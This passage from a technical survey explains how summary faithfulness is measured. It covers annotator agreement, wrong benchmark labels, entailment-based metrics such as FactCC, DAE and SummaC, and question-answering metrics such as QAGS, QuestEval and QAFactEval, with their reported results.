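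Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, yet in the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was as low as 0 in places. They then discussed their disagreements and were encouraged to keep their original judgments if they were confident. After the discussion, alpha was 0.75 for telling "consistent" from "unwanted" summaries. It was 0.68 with "benign" as a third category, and 0.58 when the third category was "questionable" instead and "benign" summaries were counted as "consistent". Background knowledge was a problem here too. After a pilot run, Bao and colleagues removed sports passages because the annotators didn't know the European terminology.

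The choice of which labels to count can change how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with 48% of its summaries affected. When benign and questionable ones also counted, its rate rose to 83% and it fell to seventh, because it added more acceptable material than its rivals did. To test detectors, Bao and colleagues treat benign summaries as consistent and questionable ones as hallucinated, so a detector that flags benign summaries loses points.

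Ding and colleagues object that "benign" and "questionable" are too vague to apply consistently. One FaithBench passage describes a day of golf with five holes-in-one, which equalled a record. Camilo Villegas made two of them. A summary wrongly says that Villegas tied the record with his two, yet one of the four annotators marked this as benign and two marked it as questionable.

Their alternative is a label called "Out-Dependent", with a formal definition. If $D$ is the document, $E$ is knowledge of the outside world and $s$ is the sentence, then $s$ is Out-Dependent when

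$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad E \cup D \vDash s$$

This label applies when the document alone does not entail the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do. Knowledge of the language counts as part of the document. Annotators who use the label must cite a reliable web page, so the label rests on evidence others can check rather than on a guess about what readers would welcome. The claim about six Masters wins gets this label. A separate label, "Ambiguous", covers sentences whose verdict depends on how one reads them.

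Ding and colleagues applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from summaries of FaithBench passages, including some summaries by newer models. About 9% of the sentences were Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, released in 2025, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. GPT-5's error rate therefore depends more on whether true additions count as errors than on its undisputed errors.

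### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

Some labels are wrong under any definition. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for such errors in TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets converted to a common yes-or-no format. They drew 160 examples from each of four datasets and had four language models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, label them with four different prompts. They then averaged the models' probabilities to get one label per example. Where this differed from the original label, two authors relabeled the example without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements.

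| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (the XSum data of Maynez and colleagues) | Summarisation | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue based on a passage | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Checking claims against evidence | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Recognising paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

When the models disagreed with the original label, they were right nearly half the time, and over two-thirds of the time when they were more than 95% confident. One BEGIN passage, for example, describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the dataset labelled the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent.

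Much of the disagreement among people came from overlooked errors. The two experts began with a kappa of 0.49 on these difficult examples, and discussion raised it to 0.85. Of the labels they changed, 69% went from consistent to inconsistent, typically because one expert had found an error the other had missed. Nahum and colleagues also hired crowd workers with only minimal qualifications, whose kappa was 0.07, barely above chance. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels.

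Correcting the labels reordered the detectors. The scores below are ROC AUC.

| Detector | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| DeBERTa, trained on entailment and then on these datasets | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| DeBERTa, trained on these datasets only | 0.84 | 0.80 |

GPT-4 rose from third place to first among nine detectors, and the second DeBERTa model, a small classifier, fell from second to eighth. Both DeBERTa models had been trained on other examples from the same four datasets, with their original labels, so they had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

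The corrections may exaggerate the large models' gain. A label could change only where the models had disagreed with it, so every correction moved the labels towards the models' combined prediction. This favours GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which contributed to that prediction. GPT-4o did not contribute and gained almost as much, but it may often give the same answers as GPT-4. The procedure also misses any wrong label that the models agreed with, so the true error rates could be higher than those in the table.

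### How high a metric can score

On the BEGIN sample, a metric that was always right would have a measured accuracy of 79%, because it would disagree with the 21% of labels that were wrong.

Annotation errors can lower balanced accuracy more. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 summaries are actually consistent, about the proportion in the XSum data, and that annotators mislabel 10% of each kind. They will label 180 summaries as consistent, but 90 of those will actually be inconsistent. A perfect metric therefore passes only half of the 180. It rejects 810 of the 820 labelled inconsistent, or 99%, so its balanced accuracy is about 74%.

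For correlations, a standard result in statistics gives a rough ceiling. If $k$ annotators judge each text, their errors are independent and alpha measures the reliability of one annotator, then the highest correlation a perfect metric can expect is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}}$$

With three workers and the alphas that Wang and colleagues reported, the highest correlation a metric could be expected to reach is 0.87 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.78 on XSum. ROUGE-1's correlations on the same data were 0.29 and 0.13, far too low for noisy labels to be the main explanation. Noise matters more when two good metrics are a few points apart, because correcting the labels could reverse their order.

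A metric can also score above the ceiling if it makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Metrics trained on a benchmark's own labels are especially likely to do this, as the drop in both DeBERTa scores suggests.

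## How do entailment metrics check a summary?

An entailment metric uses a model trained for natural language inference, treating the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. The score is usually the probability the model assigns to entailment. Four designs from 2019 to 2021 differ in how much text the model compares at once, from a whole article to a single grammatical relation, and in the model's training examples.

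### The whole article as premise

The simplest design is to give the entire article to a model trained on existing entailment data. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues tested this with two versions of BERT. They trained one on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs labelled for entailment, and the other on FEVER, which pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The test set was 503 sentences from generated summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. Balanced accuracy was 51.5% for the MNLI version and 52.1% for the FEVER version, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

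Both versions labeled almost every sentence consistent. Their F1 scores were only 0.09, and about 85% of the sentences in this dataset are consistent, which implies that each version detected about 5% of the inconsistent ones.

One reason is the length of the articles. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* that MNLI premises average 28 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the articles in the six-dataset benchmark by Laban and colleagues average 679 tokens and 22 sentences. Most models of the period accepted at most 512 tokens, so they cut off the end of a long article. Schuster and colleagues found that a model trained on short pairs could handle somewhat longer premises, but its accuracy dropped above 400 tokens.

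In one example, Laban and colleagues compared a short article with a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the article did not support. Given the full article and summary, a competitive entailment model still put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

Entailment models also make mistakes on single sentences. In an example from Falke and colleagues, the source sentence is about a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife, which opened for inspection a day after his death. One generated summary was "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models they tested gave this false sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Nearly all its words occur in the source, and entailment models tend to give higher scores to sentences that share words with the source. The problem is probably worse with a whole article,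 which contains more words that a false summary could share.

### FactCC and its artificial errors

Kryściński and colleagues suspected that the training data was also to blame, because news articles differ from the texts in MNLI and FEVER, and summarisers make errors of their own. Human labels for a large training set would have cost too much, so they wrote a program to produce the examples. It works as follows:

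1. Pick a random sentence from a CNN/DailyMail article and pair it with the article as a consistent example.
2. Paraphrase the sentence by machine-translating it into another language and back. The result is a second consistent example.
3. Apply each of the harmful changes in the table below to both versions, and label the results inconsistent.
4. Add noise to examples of both kinds by randomly repeating or deleting words.

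| Harmful change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Number swap | a lien of 12.6 million dollars | a lien of 3.45 million dollars |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |

The new names and numbers come from the same article. The noise is there because summarisers sometimes garble their output, and a repeated word does not make a sentence false.

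This procedure produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them inconsistent. FactCC is BERT trained on these examples. It also compares one summary sentence with the whole article. On the 503 test sentences, its balanced accuracy was 74.2% and its F1 score was 0.51, which implies that it caught about 60% of the inconsistent sentences and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the consistent ones. Because consistent sentences were far more common, more than half of the sentences it flagged were consistent.

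A second version, FactCCX, also highlights the part of the article that is relevant to the claim and the part of the claim that looks wrong. Its balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 72.9%. Crowd workers who saw the highlights finished 21% faster, and their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still poor. Some of that rise may be just because the highlights steered everyone towards the same answer.

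FactCC's training data leaves out several kinds of error. Every claim starts as a single article sentence, so the data contains no claims that combine several sentences. The swapped names all occur in the article, so the data contains no invented names either. When Kryściński and colleagues read the examples that their models misclassified, most involved violations of common sense, which are hard to produce by rule. FactCC also checks summary sentences one at a time, so it can't check whether "he" refers to the right person in the previous sentence. Errors of this kind are common in CNN/DailyMail summaries.

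In 2021 Goyal and Durrett compared artificial errors of this kind with real ones. On CNN/DailyMail, most real errors came from compressing or merging sentences. One summary put two boys "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but the boys were in hospital after a trip there. In the artificial data, almost all errors about events were swapped pronouns. On XSum, most real errors added new material.

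They then trained a sentence classifier on FactCC-style examples made from each dataset. On artificial examples held back from training, it scored 96% for both datasets. On real summaries, it scored 72% for CNN/DailyMail and 51% for XSum, so what it had learned from artificial errors did not help on XSum.

Mislabelled training data, as well as unrealistic errors, may help explain the XSum result. Goyal and Durrett made the artificial XSum examples by altering reference summaries, and they treated the unaltered summaries as consistent. Most XSum references contain hallucinations, so many of the "consistent" training examples were probably mislabelled.

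### DAE and grammatical relations

A single verdict on a sentence doesn't show which part of it is wrong, so *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) splits the sentence into grammatical relations. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link, for instance as a subject or a modifier. Dependency arc entailment (DAE) then checks whether the source supports the relation expressed by each link, or arc.

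One of their later examples is a summary in which seven games are arrested. The article mentions seven games, which supports the arc between "seven" and "games", but it doesn't support the arc between "games" and "arrested".

DAE uses ELECTRA, a pretrained model similar to BERT, to represent each word of the source and the summary sentence as a vector that depends on its context. For an arc $a$, it joins the vectors of the two linked words and of the arc's label into one vector $\mathbf{r}_a$. A final layer with learned weights $W$ turns this into probabilities for "entailed" and "not entailed":

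$$p(y \mid a; x) = \text{softmax}(W \mathbf{r}_a)$$

Here $x$ is the source and $y$ is the verdict. The arc score $s(a)$ is the probability of "entailed". A sentence with the arcs $a_1, \dots, a_n$ gets the mean of its arc scores:

$$\text{sentence score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} s(a_k)$$

Goyal and Durrett score a sentence by the mean of its arc scores. Under their definition, one unsupported arc makes a sentence unfaithful, so the lowest score would be the natural choice, but they found it very unstable. The mean dilutes errors, so a sentence with nine arcs at 0.95 and one at 0.05 still gets 0.86. This matters more for deciding whether one sentence is acceptable than for ranking two similar sentences. In their 2021 study, they counted the whole summary as unfaithful if the model rejected any arc.

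Labelling arcs by hand is difficult, so Goyal and Durrett derived the labels from paraphrases. A paraphrasing model generated ten versions of each of 20,000 sentences, and they assumed that the lowest-ranked versions contained errors. An arc in one of these versions counted as supported if it also occurred in the original sentence or in a trusted paraphrase. If it occurred only in the poor versions, it counted as unsupported. Arcs that also appeared in the top-ranked version, but not in the original or the trusted paraphrase, got no label. On 100 sentence pairs that Goyal and Durrett labelled by hand, the automatic labels agreed with theirs 82% of the time.

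They tested DAE on 373 source sentences collected by Falke and colleagues, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The table shows how often each method scored the correct one higher. The FactCC figure comes from Kryściński and colleagues.

| Method | Correct sentence ranked higher |
|---|---|
| FactCC | 70.0% |
| BERT trained on MNLI | 72.3% |
| Share of arcs that also occur in the source | 74.8% |
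| ELECTRA trained on MNLI | 82.0% |
| DAE | 83.6% |
| People | 83.9% |

DAE and an ordinary entailment model built on ELECTRA both came close to human performance, with DAE ranking only about six more of the 373 pairs correctly. Most of the improvement over BERT therefore came from the better pretrained model. The evidence for using arcs is that when Goyal and Durrett trained a sentence-level version of ELECTRA on the same paraphrases, it ranked only 73.9% of the pairs correctly, ten points fewer than DAE.

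In their 2021 study, they also trained DAE on three kinds of data and tested it on real summaries. The training data in the first two rows are artificial examples made from the same dataset as the test summaries. The figures are balanced accuracy.

| Training data | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC-style changes | 76.7% | 51.2% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 72.1% | 53.0% |
| 2,000 XSum texts labelled by people | at most 55.9% | 78.7% |

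On XSum, training on 2,000 human-labelled examples worked far better than training on 40,000 or 50,000 artificial ones. A sentence classifier trained on the same 2,000 examples reached only 65.6%. DAE did better because the annotators had highlighted the unsupported words, so its training data marked which arcs were wrong. DAE also worked on summarisers whose output it had not seen in training, provided they had been trained on XSum. It did not transfer to CNN/DailyMail, where systems make different errors.

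DAE can miss an error that comes from leaving something out. In one example that Falke and colleagues collected, the article says what will happen *if* a federal judge approves new police training materials, but the summary says the judge has approved them. The relations between "judge", "approved" and "materials" are all in the article, and the summary has no arc for the missing "if". Negation and words such as "all" or "some" are also difficult, because the arcs don't mark them and the model has to pick them up from context. DAE sometimes rejects harmless synonyms, such as "changes" for "variations".

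### SummaC and its matrix of sentence pairs

Laban and colleagues kept ordinary entailment models and changed the input. Their metric, SummaC, splits the article into $M$ sentences and the summary into $N$ sentences, and runs the model on every pair. This gives an $M \times N$ matrix of entailment probabilities. For the summary that scored 0.91 as a whole, the matrix is:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
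|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot", since it needs no further training), takes the highest value in each column and averages them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i} E_{ij}$$

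$E_{ij}$ is the probability that article sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$. The score takes the maximum over article sentences because one supporting sentence is enough, then the mean over summary sentences because each of them needs support. Here the score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, it would be 0.985. A user can also see from the matrix which sentence to distrust.

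Falke and colleagues had used the same formula in 2019 without success. SummaC-ZS does better mainly because of its entailment model. Its balanced accuracy on the six datasets was 72.1% with a large pretrained model, compared with 56.9% with an older attention-based model of the kind they had tried.

Taking the maximum makes the score depend on a single cell of the matrix. If the model wrongly gives an irrelevant sentence a high score, that error overrides every correct low score in the column, even when another sentence in the article contradicts the claim. The other version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column by counting how many values fall into each of several equal intervals. With five intervals, the first column above becomes [2, 0, 1, 0, 1], because two values are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8.

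The actual metric uses 50 intervals. A convolutional layer, here just one learned weight per interval, turns the 50 counts into a score for each summary sentence, and the metric averages these scores over the summary. Laban and colleagues trained the weights on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. With so few weights, the layer can memorise little of what is peculiar to those examples, though nobody has shown that these peculiarities do no harm. SummaC-Conv scored 74.4% on the six datasets, but a user can no longer trace a low score to a particular pair of sentences.

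Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, could not reproduce the 72.1% reported for SummaC-ZS. The SummaC paper describes a score based on the entailment probability alone, but the published code subtracts the contradiction probability by default. Glover and colleagues got 75.1% with entailment alone and 69.0% with the subtraction. This six-point gap is larger than the published gap between SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv. They also learned from Laban and colleagues that the published result used decision thresholds tuned on the test data.

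### How finely to split the text

Laban and colleagues varied the size of the text units to check whether splitting caused the improvement. The table gives balanced accuracy on the six datasets for two entailment models, one trained only on MNLI and the other on both MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-checking collection. SummaC-Conv has no result for whole articles because it needs several article units to count.

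| Article units | Summary units | MNLI, ZS | MNLI, Conv | MNLI + VitaminC, ZS | MNLI + VitaminC, Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4% | | 72.1% | |
| Whole text | Sentences | 57.4% | | 73.1% | |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 64.7% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Two sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
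| Sentences | Whole text | 58.7% | 61.1% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

For the MNLI model, accuracy rises from 56.4% with whole texts to 73.5% with two-sentence blocks and SummaC-Conv. Splitting the texts adds nearly 15 points, and switching to SummaC-Conv adds about two more. Accuracy is low in the bottom row because a single article sentence rarely supports a whole summary.

Splitting the texts into sentences hardly helps the model that was also trained on VitaminC. SummaC-ZS scores 72.1% with that model either way. Glover and colleagues saw the same difference when they compared three entailment models, each scoring one summary sentence at a time. The middle column of the table below gives the average premise length in the named collection, as counted by Schuster and colleagues. "Whole article" means up to 500 tokens.

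| Training data | Premise length, in tokens | Whole article | Single article sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 28 | 58.8% | 74.3% |
| ANLI | 80 | 60.6% | 72.7% |
| VitaminC and MNLI | 43 (VitaminC) | 76.4% | 75.1% |

These results suggest that short training premises are only part of the problem. ANLI has the longest premises of the three, yet the model trained on it does badly with whole articles, while the one trained on VitaminC does well. VitaminC is built from revisions to Wikipedia, and many of its examples pair a claim with two nearly identical sentences, one that supports it and one that contradicts it. Counting shared words doesn't help tell these sentences apart, so a model trained on them may be less easily misled when an article contains most of the words in a false summary. The three models differ in other ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of the training data.

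Larger models were also better at handling long premises. *TRUE* (2022) tested a pretrained T5 model with 11 billion parameters, further trained on ANLI. The model's ROC AUC was still above 0.825 on sources of more than 500 tokens. Its average over 11 datasets was 0.815, compared with 0.768 for a smaller version. Splitting the article was therefore less necessary for stronger models than for the entailment models of 2019 to 2021.

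### Claims that draw on several sentences

Splitting the article into sentences can also lead a metric to underrate a faithful summary that combines facts from several of them. Suppose one sentence of the mayoral article says Goldsmith is running for mayor, and another says Johnson is the mayor and will step down. The summary "Goldsmith hopes to succeed Johnson" is faithful, but neither sentence entails it alone. SummaC compares the claim with one sentence at a time and may give it a low score each time. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It could affect XSum most, because its one-sentence summaries often combine facts from across an article.

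FactCC and DAE can take the whole article as input, up to their length limit, so they could in principle connect the two facts. But their artificial training examples rarely require this, because each starts from a single sentence.

Schuster and colleagues ran the entailment model twice. The first pass scores every article sentence against the claim. The second joins the sentences that most strongly support the claim with those that most strongly contradict it, and uses the result as a new premise, so the model can use supporting and contradicting evidence together. However, a sentence that means little without its neighbours may score too low in the first pass to reach the second. On the six datasets, the second pass left average balanced accuracy unchanged at 73.3%, although it raised the XSum score from 59.3% to 62.7%.

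Glover and colleagues used the VitaminC model to compare checking a summary against single sentences with checking it against the whole article, and neither was best on every dataset. Using the whole article raised balanced accuracy on the XSum data from 65.6% to 69.8%, as one would expect if XSum summaries combine facts from distant parts of the article. But it raised the score by about as much on SummEval, which contains only CNN/DailyMail summaries, and lowered the score on the FactCC test set from 89.9% to 84.6%.

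Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, give the example of a claim that rests on sentences 1, 3 and 6 of a document. Their metric, SCALE, divides the document into much larger chunks and asks Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, whether each chunk implies the claim. The score is the highest probability of "yes" across the chunks. They also built a test set from 52 television scripts averaging about 6,000 tokens. SCALE beat its competitors in most of their tests, but it used a different language model from the earlier sentence-splitting metrics, so the larger chunks may not explain all of the improvement. SCALE still judges each chunk separately, so it can miss support for a claim when the evidence is divided between two chunks.

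## How do question-answering metrics check a summary?

A question-answering metric turns the details of a summary into questions, answers them from the source, and checks whether the answers match. In an example from *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a summary says that the Knicks beat the Bucks, but the article says they beat the Rockets. A question generator produces "Who did the Knicks beat?", with "the Bucks" as the expected answer. A second model answers "the Rockets" from the article, so the summary gets a low score. Several questions can test different details of the same sentence, whereas an entailment metric usually gives the whole sentence one verdict.

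### QAGS

Wang and colleagues start from an ideal score. Let $X$ be the source, $Y$ the summary, $Q$ a question and $A$ an answer. The consistency of the summary is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q \sim p(Q \mid Y)}\big[\,D\big(p(A \mid Q, X),\; p(A \mid Q, Y)\big)\big]$$

Here $p(Q \mid Y)$ is the probability of each question given the summary, and $D$ measures how similar the answers from the source are to those from the summary. The score is the average similarity over all possible questions about the summary. Because the questions come only from the summary, leaving something out does not lower the score, and an article used as its own summary gets a perfect score.

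There are too many possible questions to compute this average. Random sampling would need a great many questions for a stable estimate, so Wang and colleagues use the most probable ones and accept some bias. Their metric, QAGS, works as follows:

1. Pick ten names and noun phrases from the summary as candidate answers.
2. Generate ten questions for each, 100 in all. The generator is BART trained on NewsQA, a collection of questions about CNN articles.
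3. Discard duplicates, questions of fewer than three tokens, and questions that the answering model cannot answer from the summary. Keep the 20 most probable of the rest.
4. Answer each question twice, from the summary and from the article. The answering model is BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, a collection based on Wikipedia that includes unanswerable questions, so it can also return "no answer".
5. Compare each pair of answers by token-level F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. The mean is the QAGS score.

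One worked example uses an article about a rugby match in which Leeds beat Castleford. Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, and the referee sent Ryan Hall to the sin-bin for the first time in his career. The summary says that Kevin Sinfield scored the try and that Hall was sent "to Leeds Rhino".

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon | 0 |
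| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | No answer | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

The score is (0 + 0 + 1) / 3, or one third. Even the matching answer comes from a flawed question, since both texts describe an unbeaten run of six matches, which could include draws.

F1 measures word overlap, so it can give partial credit to a wrong answer. In another example from the paper, the article names an attacker as Usman Khan and the summary calls him Faisal Khan. The answers share one of two words, so the error still scores 0.5. F1 can also give a correct answer no credit. For the question "Where were the birds found?", the answer from an article about mummified ibises was "six separate catacombs" and the answer from its summary was "ancient Egypt". Both are correct, but they score 0 because they have no words in common.

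### FEQA and QuestEval

The metric in *FEQA* also generates questions from the summary alone, but it answers them only from the article. It masks a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence, generates a question about it, and treats the masked phrase as the expected answer. For example, one summary says that the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a match. Masking "Dean Marney" produces the clumsy question "Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?" The answer from the article is Ross Wallace, not Dean Marney, which reveals the error.

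Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions from the source so that omissions would count too. Suppose that the generator writes $n$ questions from the summary, that $r_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$, and that $a_i$ is the answer the model finds in the document. The precision half of the metric is essentially FEQA:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F1(a_i, r_i)$$

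The recall half generates questions from the document and measures how likely the summary is to answer them:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,(1 - u_j)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $u_j$ is the probability that the summary does not answer question $j$ from the document. The weight $w_j$ reflects the question's importance and comes from a classifier trained to predict which questions a reference summary would answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two halves.

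An article about a guard who slipped at Buckingham Palace might yield the question "Where was the Changing of the Guard held?" A summary that omits the place loses recall because the question can't be answered from it. A summary that wrongly puts the ceremony at St James's Palace gets recall credit because it does answer the question. Only the precision half can catch that error. Scialom and colleagues accepted this flaw in recall because F1 would give no credit for a correct answer in different words, such as "ACL" for "Association for Computational Linguistics".

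The combined score is harder to interpret as a measure of faithfulness because a faithful but incomplete summary can get the same score as one with errors. For example, a summary with perfect precision and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.57, the same as one whose precision and recall are both 0.57.

### The developers' own results

The developers of all three metrics reported Pearson correlations with human judgements of faithfulness.

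| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| FEQA | 0.320 | 0.263 |
| QuestEval | 0.420 | 0.290 |
| QuestEval, precision half only | 0.465 | 0.327 |
| QuestEval, recall half only | 0.305 | 0.139 |

The rows can't be used to rank the metrics because the test data differ. Wang and colleagues used 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries and 239 XSum summaries that they had collected. FEQA's figures are for single sentences from several systems. Scialom and colleagues used SummEval for CNN/DailyMail and Wang's 239 summaries for XSum. When they ran their own implementation of QAGS on SummEval, its correlation was only 0.204. Pagnoni and colleagues also found much weaker correlations for QAGS and FEQA on the FRANK data.

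On Wang's CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS had a much higher correlation than ROUGE-2 (0.177) and the best word-overlap metric, a version of BLEU (0.297). On XSum, its correlation was only slightly higher than ROUGE-1's, at 0.175 compared with 0.132. A correlation based on 239 summaries has a sampling error of about 0.06, so that difference could easily be chance.

The XSum test was also artificial because Wang and colleagues put the reference summary back into the article for both their annotators and QAGS. Details that appeared only in the reference therefore counted as supported. Someone checking a new summary usually has no such sentence to add, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use.

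In QuestEval's results, leaving out the recall half improves the correlation with faithfulness on both datasets, so the precision half alone is the better measure of faithfulness. The recall half helps with relevance, meaning whether a summary selects the important content. On SummEval, the correlation with relevance is 0.222 for precision alone and 0.392 for the full metric.

Wang and colleagues also tried QAGS on the 373 sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues. It ranked the correct sentence higher 72.1% of the time, slightly more often than FactCC but much less often than DAE.

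### Which components matter

Wang and colleagues changed one part of QAGS at a time. In the table, perplexity measures how badly the question generator predicts human-written questions, so lower is better.

| Version of QAGS | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| Weaker answering model (76.0 on SQuAD instead of 81.6) | 0.552 | 0.207 |
| Stronger answering model (84.4 on SQuAD) | 0.514 | 0.181 |
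| Weaker question generator (perplexity 18.6 instead of 5.5) | 0.479 | 0.164 |
| Question generator trained on Wikipedia instead of news | 0.515 | 0.153 |
| 5 questions instead of 20 | 0.416 | 0.156 |
| 10 questions | 0.412 | 0.155 |
| 50 questions | 0.579 | 0.177 |
| Exact match instead of F1 | 0.460 | 0.181 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the number of questions made the largest difference, with most of the gain coming between 10 and 20 questions. Using question-answering models that scored higher on SQuAD did not improve the metric. On XSum, no change made much difference.

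The answering model may still not have been good enough. Wang and colleagues read 400 questions from the XSum test along with the model's answers. The model answered 32.5% of them wrongly from the article, compared with 1.75% from the summary. An article contains many more plausible wrong answers than a short summary does. In another 8% of cases, both answers were correct but F1 failed to match them. *FEQA* reports that the answering model behaved correctly on 78 of the 100 question-answer pairs checked.

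Fabbri and colleagues searched for the best combination of components and called it QAFactEval. They then replaced one component at a time and measured balanced accuracy on validation data from Laban and colleagues' six-dataset benchmark, after changing some of the benchmark's labels.

| Change to QAFactEval | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Ask only about named entities, not all noun phrases | 66.4% |
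| Use a smaller question generator, T5 trained on SQuAD | 67.0% |
| Use the weakest of the answering models tested | 75.7% |
| Compare answers by token-level F1 | 71.7% |
| Compare answers by exact match | 68.4% |
| Keep questions that the summary itself cannot answer | 73.8% |
| Give no penalty when the article cannot answer | 72.1% |
| Make both of the last two changes | 67.4% |

Asking only about named entities works poorly because a summary contains three on average, so most of its content goes untested. To compare answers, QAFactEval uses a model trained on 40,000 human judgements of whether two answers match, so it can recognise paraphrases. Q², a question-answering metric for dialogue, compares answers with an entailment model.

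The best question generator was BART trained to turn statements into questions. Its questions are long and stay close to the summary's wording, which helps the answering model find the right passage. In one summary, the football pundit Paul Merson "is not happy with" Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. BART generated the ungrammatical question "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", and the answer from the article matched the answer from the summary perfectly. A more fluent generator produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" The answer from the article was then "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored 0.30 even though the summary is faithful.

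QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 77.8% on the test data, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval. Fabbri and colleagues describe this difference of 9.6 percentage points as a 14% improvement, which is a relative figure. The best entailment metric they compared, a model trained on MNLI and applied sentence by sentence, scored 75.7%. Combining QAFactEval with SummaC-Conv and training the combination on labelled examples from each dataset raised the average to 79.5%. They report a statistically significant improvement over earlier metrics only for this combined version. The two approaches evidently catch partly different errors, but the evidence that asking questions is better than testing entailment is weak.

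### Errors hidden in the questions

Maynez and colleagues built their own question-answering metric for their XSum study, but its scores were almost unrelated to faithfulness. The Spearman correlation was 0.044, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1 and 0.431 for an entailment model. The metric used only about 1.5 questions per summary, far fewer than QAGS.

One of the hallucinated summaries says a coal mine in South Yorkshire "has collapsed". The generated question was "What type of mine has collapsed?", and the answer found in the article was "coal", as expected. But the question includes the collapse as a premise, so any article about a coal mine could produce the same answer. Another hallucinated summary describes a "Star Wars actor James Davis" who was locked in a caravan. The question "Who said he was locked in a caravan?" produced the expected answer, "Davis", but didn't test whether he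 was a Star Wars actor.

Each question tests only one detail of a claim and copies the rest from the summary. If the copied part is false, the answering model may still find the expected phrase in the article and return it. Maynez and colleagues suggest two further causes of the low correlation. Their question generator was trained on human-written text, not on summarisers' output, and matching answers may be poor evidence of faithfulness for summaries as abstractive as XSum's.

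Their result does not rule out the whole approach, since Fabbri and colleagues measured Pearson correlations of 0.29 for QAFactEval and 0.45 for QuestEval on summaries from the same collection. One reason may be that both metrics can reject a question as unanswerable. If the article never mentions a collapse, a good answering model should return "no answer" instead of "coal". Scialom and colleagues trained QuestEval to do this by pairing questions with unrelated paragraphs, which raised its correlation on XSum from 0.285 to 0.304 when all questions had equal weight.

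The same safeguard sometimes rejects good questions. Fabbri and colleagues describe an article in which the band Twisted Sister announces two shows in memory of a bandmate. The summary sentence "The band will perform two shows" is correct, but the answering model labeled the question "Who will perform two shows?" unanswerable, so the score was 0. When forced to answer, the model gave "Twisted Sister", which would have scored 0.80.

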